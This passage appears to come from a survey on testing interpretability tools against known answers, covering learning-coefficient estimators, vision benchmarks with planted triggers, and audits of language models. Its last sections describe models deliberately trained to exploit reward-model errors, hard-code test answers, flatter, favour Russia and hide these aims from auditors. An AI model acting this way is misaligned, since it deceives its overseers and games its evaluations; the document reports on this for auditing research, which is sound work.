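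A correct tool would therefore fail if researchers applied it to a pizza network and scored it against the clock algorithm. The original analysis was right about its own network, but it does not apply to every network trained on modular addition. Before using a network of this kind as a test model, researchers have to establish which algorithm it learned.

### The local learning coefficient

For a tool that returns a single number, researchers need only the true value of that number and not the network's algorithm. The local learning coefficient is the best-developed case. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is around the trained weights *w*\* for other weights that work almost as well. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at *w*\*, where the loss is the average error over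 all possible data. As ε shrinks towards zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (−log ε)^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in simple cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two weights. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the volume scales as ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Halving ε halves the volume in the first case but reduces it by only about 16% in the second. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. It is usually lower for neural networks, because many changes to their weights have little or no effect on what they compute. A low λ therefore suggests a simpler solution.

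Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = *n*β(E[*Lₙ*(*w*)] − *Lₙ*(*w*\*)).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, β is 1/log *n*, and *Lₙ* is the average loss on those examples. The expectation E averages over weights *w* sampled with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*Lₙ*(*w*) − γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²/2). The second term in the exponent keeps the samples close to the trained weights *w*\*, and γ sets how strongly.

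With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. In the simplest case, a bowl-shaped minimum, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2*n*β) and so adds 1/2 to the estimate, while a direction where the loss is completely flat adds nothing.

Drawing the samples is the hard part. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards *w*\* and adds random noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the existing proofs of SGLD's correctness rely on assumptions that fail for some networks with flat directions. Only a test on networks with a known λ can show whether the estimates are right.

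### Deep linear networks as an answer key

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different settings of its weights give the same output, because a change in one layer can cancel a change in the next. Mathematicians have worked out exact values of λ for these networks, including ones with millions of weights. For most other networks, the only exact method is a procedure from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which is impractical at that size.

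Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but have different values of λ. One example is a two-layer network in which each layer is a 2 × 2 matrix and the correct output is always zero. It has eight weights, so λ would be 4 if the loss rose quadratically in every direction. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, the output stays at zero only while all four weights of the first matrix do. Only four directions raise the loss, so λ is 2. If both matrices are zero, the output is the same, but there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss, and λ is 1.5.

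Lau and colleagues reported accurate estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note, that test used randomly generated weights and compared each estimate with the lowest λ possible for the task. The true value at those weights could have been higher. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that on small ReLU networks, SGLD, which uses a batch of data at each step, gave nearly identical results to an older method that uses the whole dataset. This suggests that using batches adds little error on those networks, but it doesn't show that either method's estimates are correct.

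Hitchcock and Hoogland built a test with exact values of λ. They start with matrices of zeros and ones, arranged so that λ can be calculated, then apply random invertible matrices between the layers, which scrambles the weights without changing λ. "Special" weights have the lowest possible λ for the task, as in the example with two zero matrices. "Generic" weights usually have a higher λ. The special networks have up to about 100 million parameters, but the generic ones have at most about 10,000, because the number of optimisation problems needed to calculate each exact value grows too fast.

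SGLD and four other samplers were tested with 50,000 steps per estimate and compared by relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, where λ is the true value and λ̂ is the estimate. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but many SGLD runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, which is enough for researchers who only want to know whether λ rose or fell during training.

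SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic weights but consistently too low at special ones. Estimates from the adaptive samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were systematically too high at generic weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. Two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, seemed to do best overall on these small networks. The adaptive samplers did better on large networks, but only special weights were available there, so their advantage might not hold for large networks with generic weights.

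When comparing special and generic weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland also chose each sampler's step size by its average accuracy against the known λ values. This is a fair way to compare samplers at their best, but nobody can tune a sampler this way when λ is unknown, so errors on such networks could be larger.

### Networks whose value is only partly known

Success on deep linear networks may not carry over to other networks. In a deep linear network, λ always equals half the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy locally to keep the loss at its minimum. In other models, half that number is only an upper limit on λ. For example, the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is at its minimum when either weight is zero. That is a single condition, so the upper limit is 1/2, but the true λ is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that their benchmark doesn't cover such cases.

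Theory has begun to provide partial answers for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits on λ. An estimate well above the limit must be wrong, but one below it could still be too high or too low.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive exact formulas for λ in two-layer networks that square the activations of their hidden neurons. With *d* inputs, *p* outputs and *K* hidden neurons, a typical solution has λ = *K*(*d* + *p* − 1)/2, up to a maximum set by *d* and *p*. For addition on a clock with 59 hours, *d* is 118 and *p* is 59, so 100 hidden neurons give λ = 8,800. This is slightly less than half the number of weights, 8,850, because each neuron's input weights can grow while its output weights shrink to compensate, leaving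 the network's output unchanged. The formula doesn't cover every solution, and one that effectively uses fewer neurons has a lower λ.

Modular addition is a useful case because networks often memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule, a delay known as grokking. Cullen and colleagues view grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a general solution with a lower one, and they report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation. If the theory is right, a sampler should at least estimate a higher λ for the memorising solution than for the general one.

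*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* compares estimates of the learning coefficient with a theoretical value on networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons. The estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical value. But that value is for an idealised network with a single addition circuit, so the gap could come from the sampler or from the trained networks differing from the ideal. Knowing the exact learning coefficient for the weights being tested would remove this ambiguity.

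Language models have no theoretical value of λ to check estimates against. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated λ for individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer they had trained on ordinary text, and compared the samplers by how stable and consistent the results were. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, while SGLD did not. RMSPropSGLD also failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas SGLD could fail and still return a plausible number. These are good reasons to prefer RMSPropSGLD, but they don't show that its estimates are accurate. On generic deep linear networks, its estimates varied little but were too high.

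### Whether the coefficient follows circuit formation

Even a perfect estimate of λ might not give researchers the information they want. Many track λ during training because its turning points have sometimes coincided with the appearance of new structure, such as the circuit that continues repeated text. If that link were reliable, researchers could use changes in λ to detect new circuits they weren't looking for.

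An informal test posted online in 2026 checked this on a toy model of superposition with two dimensions. Late in training, the effective rank of the model's weights can jump from about 1.81 to 2, when the network begins to use both dimensions fully. The experimenter trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, and only about a quarter showed a clean jump. In those, λ was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

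The experimenter then trained networks under conditions in which no such jump happens. λ drifted about three times as much in these networks as under the usual conditions, though it should have stayed fairly steady if it changed mainly when new structure formed. The timing also didn't fit this hypothesis, because the features appeared early, around step 700, while the effect on λ came with the late jump.

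Results from one tiny architecture may not apply to transformers, and some of the drift could come from errors in the sampler. The test still refutes the general claim that a change in λ means a circuit is forming. Researchers who use λ to detect circuit formation need control runs in which no circuit forms, and a second measurement to confirm what changed.

### Populations of networks

The experiment with 20 seeds shows why results on a single network can mislead. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) provide networks for testing such results on a much larger scale. They trained 12 sets of networks, about 2,500 in all, and saved more than 60,000 checkpoints from different stages of training. Ten of the sets are image classifiers, one is GPT-2 language models, and one is networks that solve a physics equation. The networks range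 from 11,000 to 900 million parameters.

Within each set, Schürholt and colleagues varied the amount or difficulty of the data relative to the network's size, which they call load, and the noisiness of training, which they call temperature. For the image and language models, they changed the load by making the networks wider or narrower. They changed the temperature through the batch size or the learning rate, and trained three networks with different seeds at each combination. The aim was to cover five phases that earlier research had identified:

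| Phase | Training loss | Curvature around the weights | Path between two trained networks | Similarity of their outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitted and undersized | High | High | Loss rises on the way | Not used |
| Underfitted | High | High | Loss falls on the way | Not used |
| Undersized | Low | Low | Loss rises on the way | Not used |
| Generalising | Low | Low | Roughly level | High |
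| Overfitted | Low | Low | Roughly level | Low |

The collection does not include local learning coefficients (λ), and the networks have no exact values to compare with, so it can't show whether an estimate of λ is accurate. Researchers could still test whether λ takes similar values across seeds, differs between phases and predicts performance on new data. The phases are a reasonable standard for testing λ because their definitions don't use it, but they would be a poor standard for a measure of curvature, which is part of the definitions.

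Any new measure should also be compared with a simple baseline, and should do better. Schürholt and colleagues summarised the weights of each ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with basic statistics such as the average in each layer, and used these to predict accuracy on test images. On networks held back for testing, the predictions explained between 54% and 92% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset. If λ can't predict accuracy better than these statistics, it is of little use for that purpose, even if it is well founded in theory.

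Testing a varied population can also reveal that a rule does not hold for every kind of network. In most of the sets, including the image classifiers, low curvature went with good performance, as many researchers would expect. But in the physics networks, the best performers had high curvature, possibly because low learning rates left other networks stuck in flat but poor solutions.

Testing λ on all 60,000 checkpoints in the collection would take three billion sampling steps, at the 50,000 steps per estimate that Hitchcock and Hoogland used. A researcher would therefore have to choose a sample of checkpoints from every phase and set, and would still need deep linear networks to check the sampler itself.

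## Vision models with known cues

Image classifiers make test models more like the networks people use. Researchers can train a full-size network in the ordinary way and still control what it learns from, because they can create or alter the training images.

Images also test tools in ways that text can't. Pixel values vary continuously, so a tool can use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels to adjust an image gradually. Vision models also use different architectures. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Finally, people can see many of the answers without training, for example that a heat map lies on a bird's beak.

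### Why the labelled object is not the answer

A network may classify an image by its background, such as the grass around a dog, so a heat map can be correct without covering the object named in the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images will learn to detect the cross, and a doctor who expects the heat map to highlight the tumour will wrongly reject a correct map that highlights the cross.

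Researchers can establish which cues a vision network uses by removing a cue and measuring the effect, or by designing the images so that only one cue predicts the label.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn at random from 2,592 possibilities. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary between pictures. A human expert named the species correctly in 97.4% of the test pictures.

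The renderer can leave out any part of a bird and show the background behind it. A part's true importance is how much the network's logit for the species falls when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training pictures so that test pictures with parts removed would resemble the training data. For these birds, they counted every species that matches the remaining parts as equally correct.

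A heat map is scored by adding up its values within each of the five parts and comparing the resulting order of the parts with the true one. The correctness score is ½ + ρ/2, averaged over the test pictures, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. If the true order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and a method swaps the first two, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average. Two other scores measure whether a method finds the parts that matter without including irrelevant ones, and whether its map shifts to the correct parts when the question is about another species.

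Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method. They ran six general-purpose methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and RISE (which hides random areas of the picture and records the output), on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and on a vision transformer. The other six combinations involved networks designed to be easier to explain or methods made for only one architecture.

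Every method was weak on correctness: they tended to find the important parts but could not rank them reliably. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another, and the general-purpose methods consistently scored better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. A ranking of methods on one architecture may therefore not hold on another.

Some of the weakness may come from the answer key, since removing one part at a time is misleading when parts are redundant. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are used, so four parts should identify a species more than 90% of the time. The true order would then depend on small differences in the logits. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the network processes each part individually, which a real network may not do.

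Controlled pictures also allow checks that don't depend on this measure. ProtoPNet, a network designed to be interpretable, explains its decisions by pairing a patch of the picture with a supposedly similar patch from a training picture. Out of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same bird part as their partner, and 26.3% touched no part of a bird.

### Synthetic pictures in 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. They also measured each part's importance by removing it, so they knew what the network depended on even where it made mistakes. This matters because their ResNet-50 had an F1 of only 0.89.

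None of the six attribution methods matched the measured importance well. All scored between 0.29 and 0.38 on a similarity score where 1 is perfect. A second score measures whether a map gives higher values to relevant pixels than to randomly chosen ones, and guessing would give 0.5. LIME reached 0.93 and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, reached 0.85, while the other four got between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME was the best method on this score but the worst on the first. Both LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the picture into regions, which in a silhouette separates the bird from the background. LIME's 0.93 is therefore mostly due to this division, and is little evidence that LIME can identify which part of the bird mattered.

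Domeniconi and colleagues designed the pictures so that only the intended cue predicts the label. They pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, randomising each shape's colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test pictures use backgrounds that were not in the training pictures. Since the networks still reached about 99% accuracy, they must have been using the shapes.

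This argument rules out reliance on the background, but it doesn't show that a network uses the whole shape. The network might recognise a triangle by one corner. A heat map that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower, because the answer key covers every pixel of the triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues could have checked this by erasing parts of the shapes and measuring the effect, as in the bird tests.

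Domeniconi and colleagues used their pictures mainly to test indirect scores for heat maps. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked whether each indirect score agreed with the overlap between heat map and shape. The widely used Average Drop agreed least. It hides the parts of a picture that a heat map marks as unimportant and measures how much confidence the network loses, so a map that marks everything as important gets a perfect score. ROAD, which removes pixels in the heat map's order of importance, then in reverse order, and compares the effects, agreed better. Domeniconi and colleagues' own score, which combines ROAD with two others, agreed best on the shapes but did about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds.

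### Triggers planted in a photograph classifier

Artificial pictures are simpler than photographs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, kept the photographs and planted cues in the network. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, after tampering with a small share of the training data. As a result, 12 triggers each cause a particular wrong answer. There are four triggers of each type:

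- Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Style triggers change the look of the whole photograph. Anything redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- Natural-feature triggers are objects that were in the photograph already. Casper and colleagues relabelled pictures containing a fork as "cicada" without changing a pixel.

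Half of the patch and style triggers work only on one kind of object. A strawberry patch, for example, makes the model classify a red wolf as a goose.

Testing a trigger on new photographs shows whether the network has learned to use it. The patches worked 92–98% of the time and the styles 82–100%, but the natural features worked only 31–43% of the time. For a natural feature such as a fork, the network may therefore have learned a narrower cue, such as a fork lying on a plate. A tool that revealed the narrower cue would be correct but could receive a lower score.

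Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a patch trigger and measured the correlation between each heat map and the true position of the patch. For comparison, they included a simple edge detector, which uses no information from the network. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the picture at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

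Occlusion had an advantage here because each trigger was a compact square. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works less well for very small cues, very large ones and combinations of several. The ground truth is also incomplete for triggers that work only when a particular object is also present. If the network classifies an image as "goose" because it contains both a strawberry and a red wolf, the wolf is part of the reason, but only the strawberry counts as correct.

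Attribution methods can find a trigger only if someone has a picture containing it. Feature-synthesis methods construct pictures from scratch by adjusting them until the network gives a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods of this kind. Four are forms of feature visualisation, which produces a picture that strongly activates one neuron. They differ in whether the neuron is the output for the wrong answer or one inside the network, and in whether the picture is built from waves (Fourier) or with a small drawing network (CPPN). Adversarial patches are optimised to cause the wrong answer in many photographs. Robust feature-level adversaries make such patches with an image generator, so that they look more like real objects. TABOR reconstructs triggers while keeping them small and simple.

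For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per trigger and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged by type of trigger.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
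| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

Two new variants of the best method scored 42% and 39%, and people who saw the pictures from all nine methods were right 49% of the time. No method revealed the style triggers reliably. Results varied widely between triggers. With the original version of the best method, 98% of people identified the fork, but with one of the new variants only 1% did. Because there were just 12 triggers, choosing different ones could easily change the ranking of the better methods.

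Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than heat maps with less input, because it doesn't need pictures of the trigger. That is a practical advantage, but they didn't compare the accuracy of the two kinds of method, since they scored heat maps by correlation and synthetic pictures by people's answers. Both kinds often failed on cues that should be easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so accidental faults could be much harder to find.

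The study also tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as a replacement for the human judges. CLIP was less accurate and disagreed with the people about which methods were best. Robust feature-level adversaries, which worked best with human judges, came last with CLIP. Anyone who replaces human judges with a model should therefore check that the two agree on the task being judged.

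### Varying how well a cue predicts the label

A trigger is an all-or-nothing cue, but networks often rely on several cues to different degrees. Researchers can train such networks by varying how strongly a visual property correlates with the label in the training data.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, did this to validate a tool before using it on skin-cancer images. The tool examines models that take pictures and text as input and answer in words. It works as follows:

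1. A CLIP-type model rates how well each picture matches each of a long list of concepts, up to tens of thousands of them.
2. For each concept *k*, a linear regression finds the direction *v*ₖ in the examined model's activations that best predicts these ratings.
3. The tool computes how much the score *S* for an answer, such as "malignant", would change if the activations moved along that direction. The importance of the concept is the average of ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ over all pictures, where *a*ᵢ are the activations for picture *i*.

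Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of simple objects that varied in eight two-valued properties, such as color (red or green) and shape (square or circular). They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an openly available model, on versions of the data in which a property's correlation with the label took one of five levels. They then measured how much the model relied on the property by changing it and recording how the answer changed.

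The tool's scores correlated with these measured effects at 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. It failed on the two position pairs (left or right, and top or bottom). Heat maps show position well, so the two kinds of tool could complement each other.

In a harder test, one property predicted the label in the same way in the training pictures and in the new pictures used to examine the model. The other correlated with the label at −0.8 in training but positively in the new pictures. The tool correctly reported a negative effect for the second property in 92% of 60 cases. A method that measures only correlations between concepts and answers was right in 18%, because its results reflected the correlation in the new pictures rather than how the model used the property.

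The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only the six pairs on which the tool had already worked, and the tool had to get only the direction of the effect right, not its size. Still, the comparison shows that reading the activations provided information that the correlational method missed. Both methods worked well when the new pictures resembled the training data, so a test without the changed correlation would not have revealed this difference.

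### Human judgement of ordinary vision networks

Although nobody knows what the individual units of an ordinary vision network represent, researchers can still measure whether people understand explanations of a unit well enough to predict its behaviour.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine pictures that strongly activate a unit (one neuron or one channel) and nine that activate it weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing is right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each of the 767 units.

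The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million pictures. People answered correctly about 80% of the time when the explanations were real photographs. Their accuracy did not improve with larger networks or more training data, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic pictures from feature visualisation helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tested them on.

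The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new photographs is among the most activating in ImageNet and the other is among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic explanations, it fell almost to chance. People had learned what the most extreme cases look like, but not how the unit behaves in general.

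The task measures how intelligible a unit is. Researchers can score each answer objectively by computing the unit's activations for both pictures, but a correct answer doesn't show that the participant has interpreted the unit correctly. For example, a unit might respond to grass, while its strongly activating pictures all happen to show dogs on lawns. A participant who believes that the unit detects dogs will still choose a dog on a lawn over a car at night. The task also doesn't test what the unit contributes to the network's decision.

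Human studies of this kind are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two pictures look to people. For a new photograph *q*, let Δ(*q*) be its average similarity to the strongly activating pictures minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

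*p* = σ(α(Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻))),

where *q*⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, *q*⁻ is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of photographs.

The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. Because each unit had only about 30 human judges, even a perfect score could have reached only about 0.82 across units. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and new participants found them easy and hard as predicted, which is stronger evidence than agreement with old data.

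The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The nine-network study had found no benefit of scale, and in this larger sample more accurate classifiers tended to score slightly lower.

DreamSim predicts people's results about as well as the data allow, even though it compares only how pictures look and has no information about what a unit does. This suggests that people could also be solving much of the task by matching pictures that look alike. If so, a researcher who trained networks to raise the score might get units for which the pictures that activate them most strongly look more alike, without learning anything new about how the networks work.

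### What should carry over to language models

A language model can ignore a pattern in its training data just as an image classifier can, so researchers who plant a behaviour in a language model also have to confirm that the model learned it. The problem with removing one part of the input at a time also arises in texts that contain several clues to the same answer.

Correlational tools should be as easy to mislead on text as on images. Janizek and colleagues' experiment is close to this case, because their model produces its answer with a language model and their tool reads its activations. There is less reason to expect the tool's trouble with left and right to carry over to text, since it may come from how the CLIP-type model labels pictures or how the examined model represents them.

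People's accuracy dropped sharply on less extreme photographs. This should also worry anyone who labels a language model's features from the texts that activate them most, since those texts are extreme examples too. The experiment on BERT in which annotators' labels changed with the dataset also gives reason to doubt such labels, although it tested a different weakness.

The rankings of individual methods probably do not carry over to language models. They changed even between VGG16 and ResNet-50, and some depended on details of the images. Occlusion did well at finding square patches, but a cue in a text may consist of words scattered over several paragraphs. Feature synthesis relies on tiny changes to pixels, but there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", so its results on images are weak evidence of how well a similar search would work on prompts.

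The findings about scale are also a poor guide to language models because they concern single neurons and channels. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their approach assumes each feature has its own unit. If larger networks spread their features over many units, the features could become easier to find with a sparse autoencoder while the units stayed as hard to understand as before.

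## Language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour such as flattery in a full-scale language model by fine-tuning it, much as they plant a trigger in a vision network. A tool passes if it helps people or programs find the behaviour when they don't already know what it is.

The ground truth is what the model does, which researchers can check by running it. They don't know how the model does it, because they chose the training data but gradient descent determined how the weights changed. If an SAE finds a latent for flattery in such a model, the latent may be a useful clue, but there is no ground truth for checking whether it is part of the mechanism. These models can therefore test whether a tool helps identify the planted behaviour, but not whether it returns the right circuit or list of features.

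### The audit of a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which the planted behaviour was a general aim concerning reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic errors.

The researchers invented 52 errors for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on generated documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five and some new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time. They concluded that the model aims for high reward-model scores in general, since nothing else connects the behaviours. The new errors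 are the better test, because the training documents had described the other five, and a model can pick up a behaviour just from reading about it. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal why it behaved as it did.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Only three could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

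The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. The key step was finding the few documents about reward models. A team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher used an SAE to find these documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active latents until they found one that fired on text about reward-model errors.

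Anthropic then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and the same sentence found the same kind of documents equally well. The SAE's success may therefore not have depended on extracting information missing from the model's answers. The SAE did better when the starting point was the chocolate omelette recipe. A search for documents similar to the recipe returned only recipes, whereas the latents active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. Switching these latents on and off showed that they contributed to the model's adding chocolate.

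The audit can't show how much data access matters, because only one team lacked it and that team may have differed in other ways. Anthropic warns against strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that a small part of the training data may not explain what is wrong with a real model.

### The 56 models of AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore automates the investigator and provides 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging the user to become attached, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the context. One is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Another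 is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into the code.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways:

- Transcript models learned from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Document models learned from 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour.

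Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The milder training uses only examples of answers that reveal nothing, while the stronger one also penalises answers that confess. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models. Without this training, transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on about 51%. In the first release, the stronger training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

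Some models in that release also had an unplanned habit of continuing past the end of their own answer and making up the user's reply. An auditor who correctly reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong because it was not in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues traced it to faulty examples in the data for the stronger training, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst case, the share of responses with a made-up reply fell from 66% to below 1%.

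The planted behaviour also needs checking. All 56 models show their behaviour more often than the original Llama, but that is a weak standard when a tool is judged to have failed if it misses the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check on versions of the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to exceed the original Qwen's rate by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. The researchers fixed these criteria in advance, and only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed.

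### Thirteen ways to equip the investigator

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. This scoring is generous because one correct guess is enough, even if the other nine are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model, which comes to 896 audits per configuration.

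Four of the extra tools are black-box tools that the agent operates itself. Prefilling lets the agent choose the opening words of the model's reply. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has the model continue plain text outside any conversation. The fourth tool, Petri, provides the results of an automated series of test conversations. Three more configurations are scaffolded versions of the first three tools, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

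The other five are white-box tools:

- The SAE tool lists the latents that are active on 50 standard questions.
- The logit lens reads the activations of a middle layer as if they were the model's final prediction of the next token.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words.
- Two steering tools add a direction to the activations and show the changed answer beside the normal one. One direction comes from comparing honest with dishonest answers, and the other from comparing openings that invite a confession with neutral ones.

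The table shows how often the agent found the behaviour, averaged over all 56 models.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools performed worse than the scaffolded ones. Activation oracles and the second steering tool were the most useful of them, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

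The type of model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document models with the milder training, but in 22.2% on transcript models with the stronger training. On those transcript models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 87% and 83% of audits on the two types of document model. Since its overall rate was 58%, it must have averaged about 31% on transcript models.

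White-box tools as a group raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document models with the milder training. They made almost no difference on transcript models with the same training, and they lowered success by almost four points on models with the stronger training. This is disappointing because the training against confession targeted the models' outputs and was not designed to disguise their activations, so one might have expected it to hurt black-box tools more.

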